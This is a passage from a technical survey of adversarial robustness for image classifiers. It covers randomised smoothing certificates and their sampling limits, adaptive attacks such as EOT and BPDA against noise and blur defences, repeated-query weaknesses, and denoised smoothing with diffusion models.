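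The failure probability α is the chance that unlucky noise samples produce a false certificate, not an attacker's chance of success. At α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction. The correction lowers their result of 49% on 500 ImageNet images to about 48% at 99.9% confidence. The small number of test images adds more uncertainty, roughly four points either way at 95% confidence.

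### The sampling ceiling

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the certified radius stays finite. If the true probability of the label were L, the chance that all n copies would agree is Lⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives L = α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At α = 0.001, this ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies:

| Copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius | At σ = 0.25 |
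|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 noisy copies of the input, but their formula gives about 218,000. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 1 is 3.8115, a value also given in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022).

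The ceiling applies even to a classifier that returns "frog" for every input, so that no perturbation can change its label. A certified accuracy of zero beyond 3.81σ is therefore due to the number of samples and does not show whether the classifier is vulnerable there. To certify a larger radius without an impractical number of samples, the defender has to increase σ and accept more errors.

### Why the base classifier must handle noise

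The theorem holds for any f, but an ordinary network usually gives a small radius or none. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise sample on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 97. Almost all the images f has to label are about that far from a natural photograph, and a network trained only on clean images has had no training on anything like them. If it labels them almost arbitrarily, pA is low and the vote may be wrong.

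Cohen and colleagues therefore train on noisy images with the same σ, and justify this with a short argument. The defender wants f to label noisy copies correctly as often as possible, so the natural goal is to maximise the logarithm of the probability of a correct label, summed over the training images. A label is either correct or not, which gives no useful gradient, so they replace correctness with the network's score for the correct class, which lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the average score is at least the average of the logarithms, which is the usual training loss on noisy images with its sign reversed. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation of the defender's goal.

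The training noise should match the prediction noise. When prediction used σ = 0.5, training at any other noise level reduced certified accuracy, and too little training noise reduced it more than too much.

The need for noise training weakens the claim that smoothing can protect any existing model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of the method's two main practical problems, because it takes compute and can reduce clean accuracy. Later work produced better base classifiers than plain noise training does, but the certificate stayed the same.

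### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, at each of three noise levels and certified 500 test images using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the column heading. In the clean column, an abstention counts as an error.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
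|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5. (A summary table in the paper credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, which the ceiling rules out.)

Certifying larger perturbations greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The best model at radius 0.5 has 67% clean accuracy, the best at radius 1.0 has 57%, and the best at radius 3.0 has 44%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

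The radii are small for images of this size. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 100 values by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by about a third of a step.

Smoothing could be compared with other certified defences only on smaller images. The strongest that Cohen and colleagues tested came from Wong and colleagues' *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (2018), whose method trains a network so that a calculation over its layers can bound the effect of every perturbation in the budget. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with the same small architecture certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing with a 110-layer network did so at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute the advantage at equal size to Wong and colleagues' training method, which constrains the network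 so heavily that many of its filters become zero. Smoothing does not constrain its base network in this way.

The comparison favours smoothing in two ways. It uses the ℓ2 norm, which suits Gaussian noise, whereas Wong and colleagues worked mainly on ℓ∞ and treated ℓ2 in an appendix. It also compares their deterministic guarantees with smoothing certificates that each have up to a 0.1% chance of being false.

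### What certification costs

On one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days, so Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth one. Prediction alone takes only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. A defender can therefore certify a sample of test images once, to measure the classifier, and use PREDICT for everyday inputs, although PREDICT does not give a radius for each input.

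Sampling still takes the most computation. According to Lin and colleagues, certification still typically takes tens of thousands of runs per image. They replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, and report that this cuts computation nearly tenfold while keeping the formal guarantees. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) analyses how much the certified radius shrinks when a defender uses fewer noisy copies. Other methods use fewer samples on easy images, but as *RRISE* (2026) notes, they still need noisy runs for each new input.

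Weakening the guarantee reduces the computation needed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a quick test, such as a threshold on the model's confidence, tuned on a small set of unlabelled images. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and a radius of only 0.14, the standard method certified 70% of images, counting both correct and incorrect labels, using 2,000 runs per image. The quick test approved 56% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label.

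In expectation, the quick test approves at most 5% of future images whose labels an attacker has flipped. This guarantee does not cover any particular image, so the test's approval rate is not comparable with certified accuracy. When Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran the full certificate on images the quick test rejected, the approved share rose to 72%, but the average number of runs rose to 829.

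### What the proof does not cover

The proof covers the majority vote but not the label from a single noisy draw, and an attacker can make single draws fail more often without changing the vote. In the frog example, a single draw mislabels the clean image 10% of the time. A perturbation of 0.5 can raise that rate to as much as 39%, and one close to the certified radius can raise it to nearly half, while the smoothed label stays "frog". The same mathematics limits how often a single draw can fail, but an attacker who can resubmit the image gets a new draw each time and may need only one failure.

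The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a base classifier whose outputs do not depend on earlier calls. Computers round the sum of a pixel value and a noise sample, and some rounded results can come from one starting value but not from another. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits this. It takes a single number x and returns 1 if subtracting 210/255 and adding it back gives exactly x after rounding. Noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test almost every time, but noisy copies of 0 pass 46% of the time. At σ = 0.5, sampling certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, or 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson bounds. Both certificates are wrong, because the smoothed label is different at 0, which is 0.82 away.

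The paper extends the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes. The classifier had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. Such a classifier has to be built on purpose. For the ordinary image classifiers tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the standard one, with negligible extra computation. The paper recommends always using the corrected version, because a company could otherwise fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

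## What weak and adaptive attacks do to noise and blur

Noise training, single-draw noise and blur have no certificate, unlike randomised smoothing, so the case for them rests on robust accuracy, which is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Adding noise or a filter to an ordinary network often raises its accuracy sharply under a standard attack, but much of that gain can disappear when the attacker accounts for the noise or filter.

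### How weak attacks go wrong

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail when the gradient is misleading, even if there are adversarial examples nearby. A defence that makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples is said to mask gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all claimed to have white-box robustness but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

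Noise masks gradients by making them random. Each run of the classifier draws a new noise sample, so the attacker computes the gradient at a different point each time. The gradient from a single run can differ greatly from the direction that would raise the loss on most draws.

Some filters block the gradient instead. Rounding every colour value to one of eight levels, for example, is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient reaches the image and PGD stays at its starting point. A very long chain of operations can have a similar effect, because its gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

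A tester can also attack the wrong model. If the tester computes perturbations on the undefended network and then filters the resulting images, the attack doesn't account for the filter. The defence may then score well even though an attacker could use the defended model's gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is suffering from masked gradients, though they caution that the list may not catch every case:

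- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

### Averaging over the noise

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard remedy for random gradients. The attacker aims at the classifier's average output over the defence's randomness, not its output on one draw. If t is a random transformation of the image, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

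∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)),

where t₁, …, tₘ are m independent draws. In the case of Gaussian noise, t(x) is simply x + η. A PGD attack with EOT repeats four steps:

1. Draw m noise samples and add each one to the current perturbed image x′.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to x′ for each noisy copy.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Move x′ a small step in the direction of the average, or of its sign, and bring the result back within the budget.

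An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each colour value, and averaging the gradient over several noise draws makes that sign more reliable. If the gradient for one value averages 0.2 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1, a single draw gives the correct sign about 58% of the time. The average of 20 draws is correct 81% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time.

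### Going around a blocked gradient

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with operations that have no useful slope. Suppose the defence applies a preprocessor g and then an ordinary network f. A preprocessor that cleans up an image usually returns something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as if it were 1. The attack step is then:

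1. Run the real preprocessor on the current perturbed image x̂ to get g(x̂).
2. Calculate the gradient of the network's loss at g(x̂).
3. Use this gradient as though it were the gradient at x̂, take a step and return to the budget.

In symbols, BPDA approximates ∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ by ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂). If g changes the image too much for this approximation to work, the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that resembles it, but only when calculating the gradient. Using the substitute in the forward run as well made the attack many times weaker or useless against two of the defences in the study. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

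An attack on plain Gaussian noise does not require backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), because the derivative of x + η with respect to x is exactly 1. An attack on Gaussian blur, which is deterministic and differentiable, requires neither BPDA nor expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defence adds noise and then rounds the result, the attacker needs EOT to handle the noise and BPDA to handle the rounding.

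### When ordinary PGD is enough

Attacks can defeat some random defences without EOT, although researchers often treat it as essential. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran published attacks on five random defences with EOT's averaging switched off. Success rates stayed between 96% and 100% when the attack took enough steps of a suitable size. Each step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps roughly averages over the randomness.

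Strong Gaussian noise was an exception. Gao and colleagues attacked the ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained for smoothing, which classified each image by a vote over 500 noisy copies. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and was targeted, so it had to produce a particular wrong label. At σ = 0.25, ordinary PGD did well when it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, 100 steps with 10 noise draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%. Both attacks calculated 1,000 gradients, so the gain came from dividing them differently between steps and draws.

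A difference of 5.5 points is modest, so using too few attack steps can weaken a test of Gaussian noise as much as using too few noise draws.

### The study by Stalder and colleagues

The 2026 study by Stalder and colleagues shows how much the results can change in practice. It tests a preprocessor that combines Gaussian noise with a bilateral filter, and reports results for each part separately. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels as a Gaussian blur does, but gives less weight to pixels of a different colour, which keeps edges sharp. The noise had a variance of 0.032 (σ ≈ 0.18), and the filter ran ten times in a row. The classifier was EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the same preprocessing used at prediction time.

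The table gives accuracy in per cent. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03, just under 8/255, and the ℓ2 budget was 0.51.

| Preprocessing | Clean | FGSM | Ordinary ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ with EOT | ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Single-draw noise | 68.5 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 49.6 | 43.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
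| Filter, then noise | 67.5 | 30.8 | 28.1 | 15.1 | 54.1 | 41.8 |

Under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, noise alone appears to raise robust accuracy from almost nothing to a quarter of the test images, but it lowers clean accuracy by six points. EOT removes about half of that gain in robust accuracy. The filter alone barely helps against either ℓ∞ attack.

The noise row also shows one of the warning signs. An iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack with the same budget, but accuracy was 25.5% under the iterative attack and 22.8% under one-step FGSM, so the noise was interfering with the iterative attack.

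Even 12.0% probably overstates the defence's robustness. The EOT attack averaged only two draws per step, compared with 20 in the sign example above. It also took 50 steps, whereas the ordinary attack took 10, so given what Gao and colleagues found, some of the fall from 25.5% to 12.0% may be due to the extra steps. The attacks in the ℓ2 and Carlini–Wagner columns used no averaging, so the 49.6% and 43.0% for noise are weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

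Under EOT, combining noise with the filter raised accuracy 18.7 points above the undefended network's, more than the 12.8-point sum of their separate gains. Running the filter 50 times at prediction instead of 10 raised accuracy to 30.8% under EOT and 47.3% under the ordinary attack, but the gap between the two attacks narrowed only from 17.6 to 16.5 points. However, gradients may become less useful when they pass through 50 filters in a row.

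The advantage of the combination did not carry over to Imagenet10, a second dataset with ten classes of larger photographs. Stalder and colleagues used stronger noise there (variance 0.1) and a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 0.015. Under EOT, accuracy was 11.5% with no preprocessing, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise, and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter, one point more than with noise alone. Accuracy with noise alone was 38.2% under the ordinary attack, so EOT made little difference, though it again averaged only two draws.

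### Noise and filters on top of adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues then added the preprocessor to larger, adversarially trained networks. One of these, a wide residual network, had 64.4% accuracy under AutoAttack without the preprocessor. With it, accuracy was 73.1% under AutoAttack and 70.9% under the EOT version. Clean accuracy was about 90% in both cases. Using EOT reduced the apparent gain from 8.7 points to 6.5.

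These networks used both noise and up to 100 filters at prediction, and the study has no matching run with noise alone, so it is unknown how much of the 6.5-point gain came from Gaussian noise. The gain was smaller for the largest network: 71.4% without the preprocessor, 74.3% with it, and 73.0% under EOT. The 71.4% figure comes from an earlier paper, which trained on three times as much synthetic data.

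Stalder and colleagues suspected gradient masking because the preprocessor helped most against ℓ2 attacks and against budgets larger than those used in training, where it should have helped least. To test this, they wrote their own attack, which leaves out the noise and calculates gradients on the filtered image. The unusually large gains at bigger budgets then disappeared. A gain of at least 5.5 points remained at the main budget across the attacks they tried, which they take as evidence of real robustness.

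That conclusion depends on the quality of the custom attack, which has two weaknesses. It assumes that filtering the clean image gives the average of the filtered noisy images, which is only approximately true because a bilateral filter is not linear. It also seems to optimise poorly. On the undefended Imagenet10 network, which has no preprocessor, it reduced accuracy to 16.1%, while the ordinary attack reduced it to 10.9%.

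### Does noise at prediction time add robustness?

Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing appears to work only to the extent that it causes mistakes, and that the protection fades as a network learns to cope with the noise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless the randomness has a principled role.

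The argument starts from a toy problem. The input is a single number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier looks at the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can shift the input by up to ε. Putting σ = 1 and ε = 0.5 into the formulas gives:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
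|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, boundary moved to suit it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Noise never increased the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack (third column). It reduced clean accuracy proportionally more than accuracy under attack, so the ratio between them improved. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. By that measure, noise helps, but the benefit shrinks when the classifier adapts and disappears with the vote. A paper that reports attack success only on images the model first classified correctly can show the same illusory gain.

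Their experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet follow the pattern. When σ was 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded against a network that had not been trained on noisy images, but they succeeded far more often after noise training. One plausible reason is that a network that labels noisy images erratically is hard to steer towards a particular wrong label, although such a network is also a poor classifier.

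This seems to contradict the certificate for randomised smoothing, where a more consistent base classifier gets a larger radius. But the toy problem has two classes and a flat boundary, so zero-mean smoothing changes no labels and the vote improves nothing. A neural network's boundary is not flat, and training with noise moves it further from the images. If the network then gives the same label to nearly all noisy copies of an image, adding noise at prediction may change little, but the smoothed label is provably stable. Gao and colleagues' argument therefore counts against using noise to confuse an attacker, and they accept that smoothing can still certify a decision.

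### One draw or a vote

Classifying from a single noisy draw has a further weakness that a robust accuracy figure may not show. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent draw, the probability that it is right on all N draws is p^N. The attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients, a model or a new perturbation.

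The table compares ten attempts on single-draw noise with one majority vote over 1,000 noisy copies, for an input with two possible labels.

| Share of draws that fail | At least one failure in ten single draws | Vote over 1,000 copies is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Practically never |
| 20% | 89% | Practically never |
| 45% | 99.7% | 0.07% |
| 55% | 99.97% | 99.9% |

If a perturbation makes 20% of noise draws fail, an attacker with ten tries has about a 90% chance of beating a defence that uses a single draw, but the perturbation does not change the majority vote. Once the failure rate reaches 55%, the vote almost always flips, and repeating it does not restore the correct label.

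This changes how large a perturbation the attacker needs. In the earlier example of a frog photograph with σ = 0.5, 90% of noisy copies get the right label and the boundary is flat. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.22 raises the failure rate to 20%, but flipping the vote takes a length of 0.64. Even without a perturbation, ten single draws include at least one wrong label 65% of the time.

Voting over fewer copies does not entirely remove the problem. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided them into groups and took the most common label in each group. For every group size, including the usual 100, accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose. The images had no adversarial perturbation, so the loss came from images on which the vote was already close. If each noisy copy has a 55% chance of getting the right label, a vote over 100 copies is wrong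 about 13% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten votes is wrong is about 75%.

This voting did not allow abstention. The PREDICT procedure of Cohen and colleagues would abstain on nearly all such images, which would prevent most wrong labels but usually leave the user without an answer.

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, so that the classifier adds the same noise samples every time and an attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack. They ran PGD against smoothing with fixed noise and with fresh noise. Robust accuracy differed between the two when the classifier used very few noisy copies of the input, but was about the same from five copies upwards. They conclude that the measured robustness comes from averaging over several nearby points, not from the attacker's ignorance of the noise.

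The experiment supports that conclusion for the PGD attack tested. The claim that a random classifier is always more vulnerable to repeated attempts holds on average over images, but fixing the noise does not prevent failures on individual images. If an image fails on 20% of noise draws, a single fixed draw has a 20% chance of being one of them, and the classifier then gets that image wrong on every attempt. Fixing the noise also invalidates the certificate, because the proof assumes fresh Gaussian noise, whereas an attacker who knows the fixed samples can optimise against them alone. PGD gained little from knowing the samples, but a stronger attack might gain more.

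*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that an attack on a random defence should count as successful only if it changes the average prediction. Evaluators typically average 10 to 30 draws, and a sample that small may record a success that was only bad luck. Judging by the average prediction is right for a system that votes across draws, but an unlucky draw is a real failure for a system that answers after one. The evaluation should therefore match the number of draws the system uses and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

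### Attacking the vote itself

An attack on randomised smoothing has to change the majority label, and a count of labels has no useful gradient. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, get around this by attacking the network's scores. Let F_y(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that the base network gives to the correct class y. The attacker looks for an image x′ within the budget that maximises

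−log E[F_y(x′ + η)],

which means making the average score for the correct class as low as possible. In practice the attacker draws m noise samples, averages the m scores, takes the logarithm and follows the gradient of the result with PGD. Success against the average score usually carries over to the vote.

The order of the average and the logarithm matters. A more obvious attack maximises E[−log F_y(x′ + η)], the average loss over noisy copies, but Salman and colleagues report that attacks of this form had proved ineffective. This is because the gradient of the average loss gives every noisy copy equal weight, whereas the gradient of the logarithm of the average score weights each copy by its current score for the correct class. If one copy scores 0.9 and another 0.01, the base network already misclassifies the second, so lowering its score further gains the attacker no votes. The average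 loss still gives that copy half the weight, while the better objective gives 99% of the weight to the first.

Salman and colleagues used up to 128 noise samples per step and found that more did not help substantially. They also tried a version of the attack that needs no gradients from the network. It multiplies each noise sample by the score of its noisy copy and averages the results, so it works even when the attacker sees only labels. This version was quite weak, which they attribute to the large random error in the estimate. On CIFAR-10, when scores are near 0.5 to 1, the attacker needs roughly 10,000 to 20,000 noisy copies to shrink the error to the size of the largest gradient a smoothed classifier can have.

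Salman and colleagues also use the attack to train better base classifiers.

Forcing an abstention is easier than changing the label, because the attacker can stop the same attack once the top label's lead is too small for PREDICT to return an answer. In the frog example with a flat boundary, changing the majority takes a perturbation of 0.64, but about 0.43 is enough to make PREDICT abstain half the time when it uses 100 copies. Using 10,000 copies raises the second figure to about 0.62, which closes most of the gap but requires a hundred times as much computation per prediction.

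Whether an abstention counts as a success for the attacker depends on the application. Salman and colleagues count abstentions as errors when they calculate robust accuracy. Leaving abstentions out of the total can make a defence appear more robust than it is.

### What the evidence on blur is worth

Gaussian blur has the least support of the four methods. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, compared several filters on about 39,000 ImageNet photographs that a standard network classified correctly. They ran 20 steps of PGD on the undefended network, passed the resulting images through each filter, and tuned the filter for the highest score on those same images. These choices favoured the defence, but Gaussian blur was still among the filters they left out of their plots for scoring 20–30% below the four best.

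One of the better filters, anisotropic diffusion, smooths an image repeatedly while preserving its edges. It restored accuracy to 72.2% when the attack changed each colour value by at most 0.01, and to 55.5% when the limit was 0.05. The attack was weak because its perturbations were tuned to a network without the filter.

In Tang and colleagues' data, accuracy with a filter first fell and then recovered as the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 100, while the undefended network's accuracy fell and stayed low. They interpret the recovery as a geometric relation between attack and defence. A simpler explanation is that the extra steps fitted the perturbation more closely to the undefended network, making it less effective against the filtered one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing works only if adversarial images are noisier than clean ones, which may not hold for more advanced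 attacks.

An adaptive attacker can easily break that assumption. Blur is linear, so blurring a perturbed image gives the blurred original plus the blurred perturbation. A perturbation that varies slowly across the image passes through almost unchanged, and one that adds 8/255 to every pixel is not weakened at all. PGD finds such perturbations by itself if the tester includes the blur in the model under attack. The closest adaptive figure is the 1.2% that Stalder and colleagues measured for the bilateral filter, a related but different filter.

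*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher accuracy from a more elaborate use of blur. Its defence, "dent", adjusts itself to each batch of test images, changing the strength of a Gaussian blur and retuning the network's normalisation layers to make the predictions more confident. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, dent raised accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 from 59.5% to 74.7%, or to 82.3% when it adjusted the network separately for each image.

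These gains cannot be credited to blur, because the network changes at the same time. They may also come partly from misleading the attacker. Wang and colleagues say that the defence updates after each attack step, so the attacker always works from an outdated gradient. They argue that this is not gradient obfuscation, because the update is deterministic and differentiable. But an outdated gradient can still send an attack in the wrong direction. They designed two attacks for dent, one that ignores the updates while optimising and one that mixes clean and adversarial images in a batch. Neither follows the gradient through the update, so 82.3% is a loose upper bound.

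### Small noise against query attacks

The case for noise is stronger against attackers who can only submit images and read the scores. Such an attacker estimates the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, and noise can hide the difference. Suppose a small change to the image lowers the correct class's score by 0.01, but the score varies between identical queries with a standard deviation of 0.1. To detect the change at two standard errors, the attacker needs about 800 queries with the change and 800 without it, compared with one of each against a deterministic classifier.

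Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone with few queries and limited knowledge of the defence. Lucas and colleagues say the same about query attacks, citing a 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues. But an attacker with a large query allowance can average the noise away, and one who works out the type of noise can do the averaging on a local substitute model.

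Voting makes noise less effective against query attacks. If the system returns scores averaged over 100 noisy copies, the variation in the example drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the attacker needs only about 8 queries of each kind. A single draw is therefore better against query attacks, but it is also the version most exposed to repeated attempts.

The same effect makes query attacks less useful for testing. Evaluators often run a gradient-free attack to check whether a defence is masking its gradients. Lucas and colleagues point out that randomness also impairs this kind of attack, so a randomised defence can pass the check and still be vulnerable to a white-box attack with EOT.

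## Stronger forms of smoothing and the limits that remain

The only property of the base classifier that affects the certificate is how often it gives each label to noisy copies of an image. Training that makes the correct label more frequent therefore gives larger certified radii without changing the proof or the CERTIFY procedure. Between 2019 and 2022, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to about 65% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 71% on ImageNet. Progress at larger radii was slower, and ℓ∞ attacks on large images remain a serious problem.

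### Training on attacks against the vote

In plain noise training, the network sees noisy copies of clean images. Salman and colleagues centre the noise on an adversarial image instead, which they find with their attack on the average score. For each training image, their method has three steps:

1. Draw m noise samples, where m is between one and eight.
2. Run a few steps of PGD or a similar attack to find a perturbation, within a chosen ℓ2 budget, that lowers the correct class's average score over those samples.
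3. Add the same samples to the perturbed image and train the network to label every noisy copy correctly.

A weak attack in step 2 makes the training less useful but can't make a certificate false, because CERTIFY still tests the finished network on fresh noise. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certified radii. It teaches the network to resist perturbations of clean images, but the vote depends on how it classifies noisy ones.

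The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Both methods use the same 110-layer network.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The extra data are ImageNet pictures for pre-training and unlabelled pictures that the network labels itself. They help at small radii but make almost no difference at radii of 1.0 and above.

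Each figure comes from the model that did best at that radius, so no single network achieves all the figures in a column. Salman and colleagues chose from a grid of up to 640 training settings, which inflates their results slightly. But with 10,000 test images, luck in that choice could explain perhaps one or two points of a 15-point gain.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the radius. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) list clean accuracy beside each certified figure in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. At radius 0.5, clean accuracy is 75.6% for Salman and colleagues' method, close to the 75% for plain noise training. At radius 1.0, it is 57.4% for Salman and colleagues' method and 66% for plain noise training.

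Salman and colleagues also attacked the older classifiers, whose accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the new models. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Sampling error aside, the new models must therefore be more robust within those budgets, whatever attacks are developed later.

Training takes more compute because, with m noise samples and T attack steps, each image needs about m(T + 1) gradient calculations instead of one. At the largest CIFAR-10 settings, that is 88. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one noise sample and at most two attack steps, which roughly doubles or triples the compute. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 still rose from 49% to 56%.

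### Denoising before classifying

A defender who already has an accurate classifier may not want to retrain it on noise. *Denoised Smoothing*, a 2020 paper by Salman and others, instead puts a separate denoising network in front of the classifier. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy, the classifier labels the result, and the vote proceeds as before. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the certificate holds even if the denoiser works poorly, although fewer labels will be correct. On ImageNet, this approach certified 33% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for plain noise training.

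Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. (Purification uses diffusion models too, but without a certified vote it has no such guarantee.) A diffusion model trains on images of the form

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise and αₜ falls as the step number t rises. Dividing by √αₜ gives the original image plus noise of variance (1 − αₜ)/αₜ. The defender therefore picks the step at which this variance equals σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √αₜ, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. At σ = 0.5, for example, the noise level becomes 1 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1, so the right step has αₜ = 0.5.

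The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius. DRT is a 2021 method that smooths an ensemble of networks.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Custom denoiser | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| DRT | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

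At radius 0.5, the diffusion version is 14 points ahead of the best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list. They claim to beat earlier smoothing methods up to radius 2.0, but in their own comparison DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, though the gaps are within the sampling error of a 1,000-image test. At 3.0, DRT leads by ten points. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very strong noise the diffusion model fills in details from the wrong class.

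Much of the improvement may come from larger models and more data. The ImageNet system combines a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, whereas Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters. A CIFAR-10 experiment partly separates these effects. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, the diffusion version certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, slightly less than the 57.6% that Carlini and colleagues list for Salman and colleagues' method without extra data. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the diffusion version's figure to 63.8%. A larger classifier pre-trained on other images reached 63.0% without fine-tuning and 65.5% with it.

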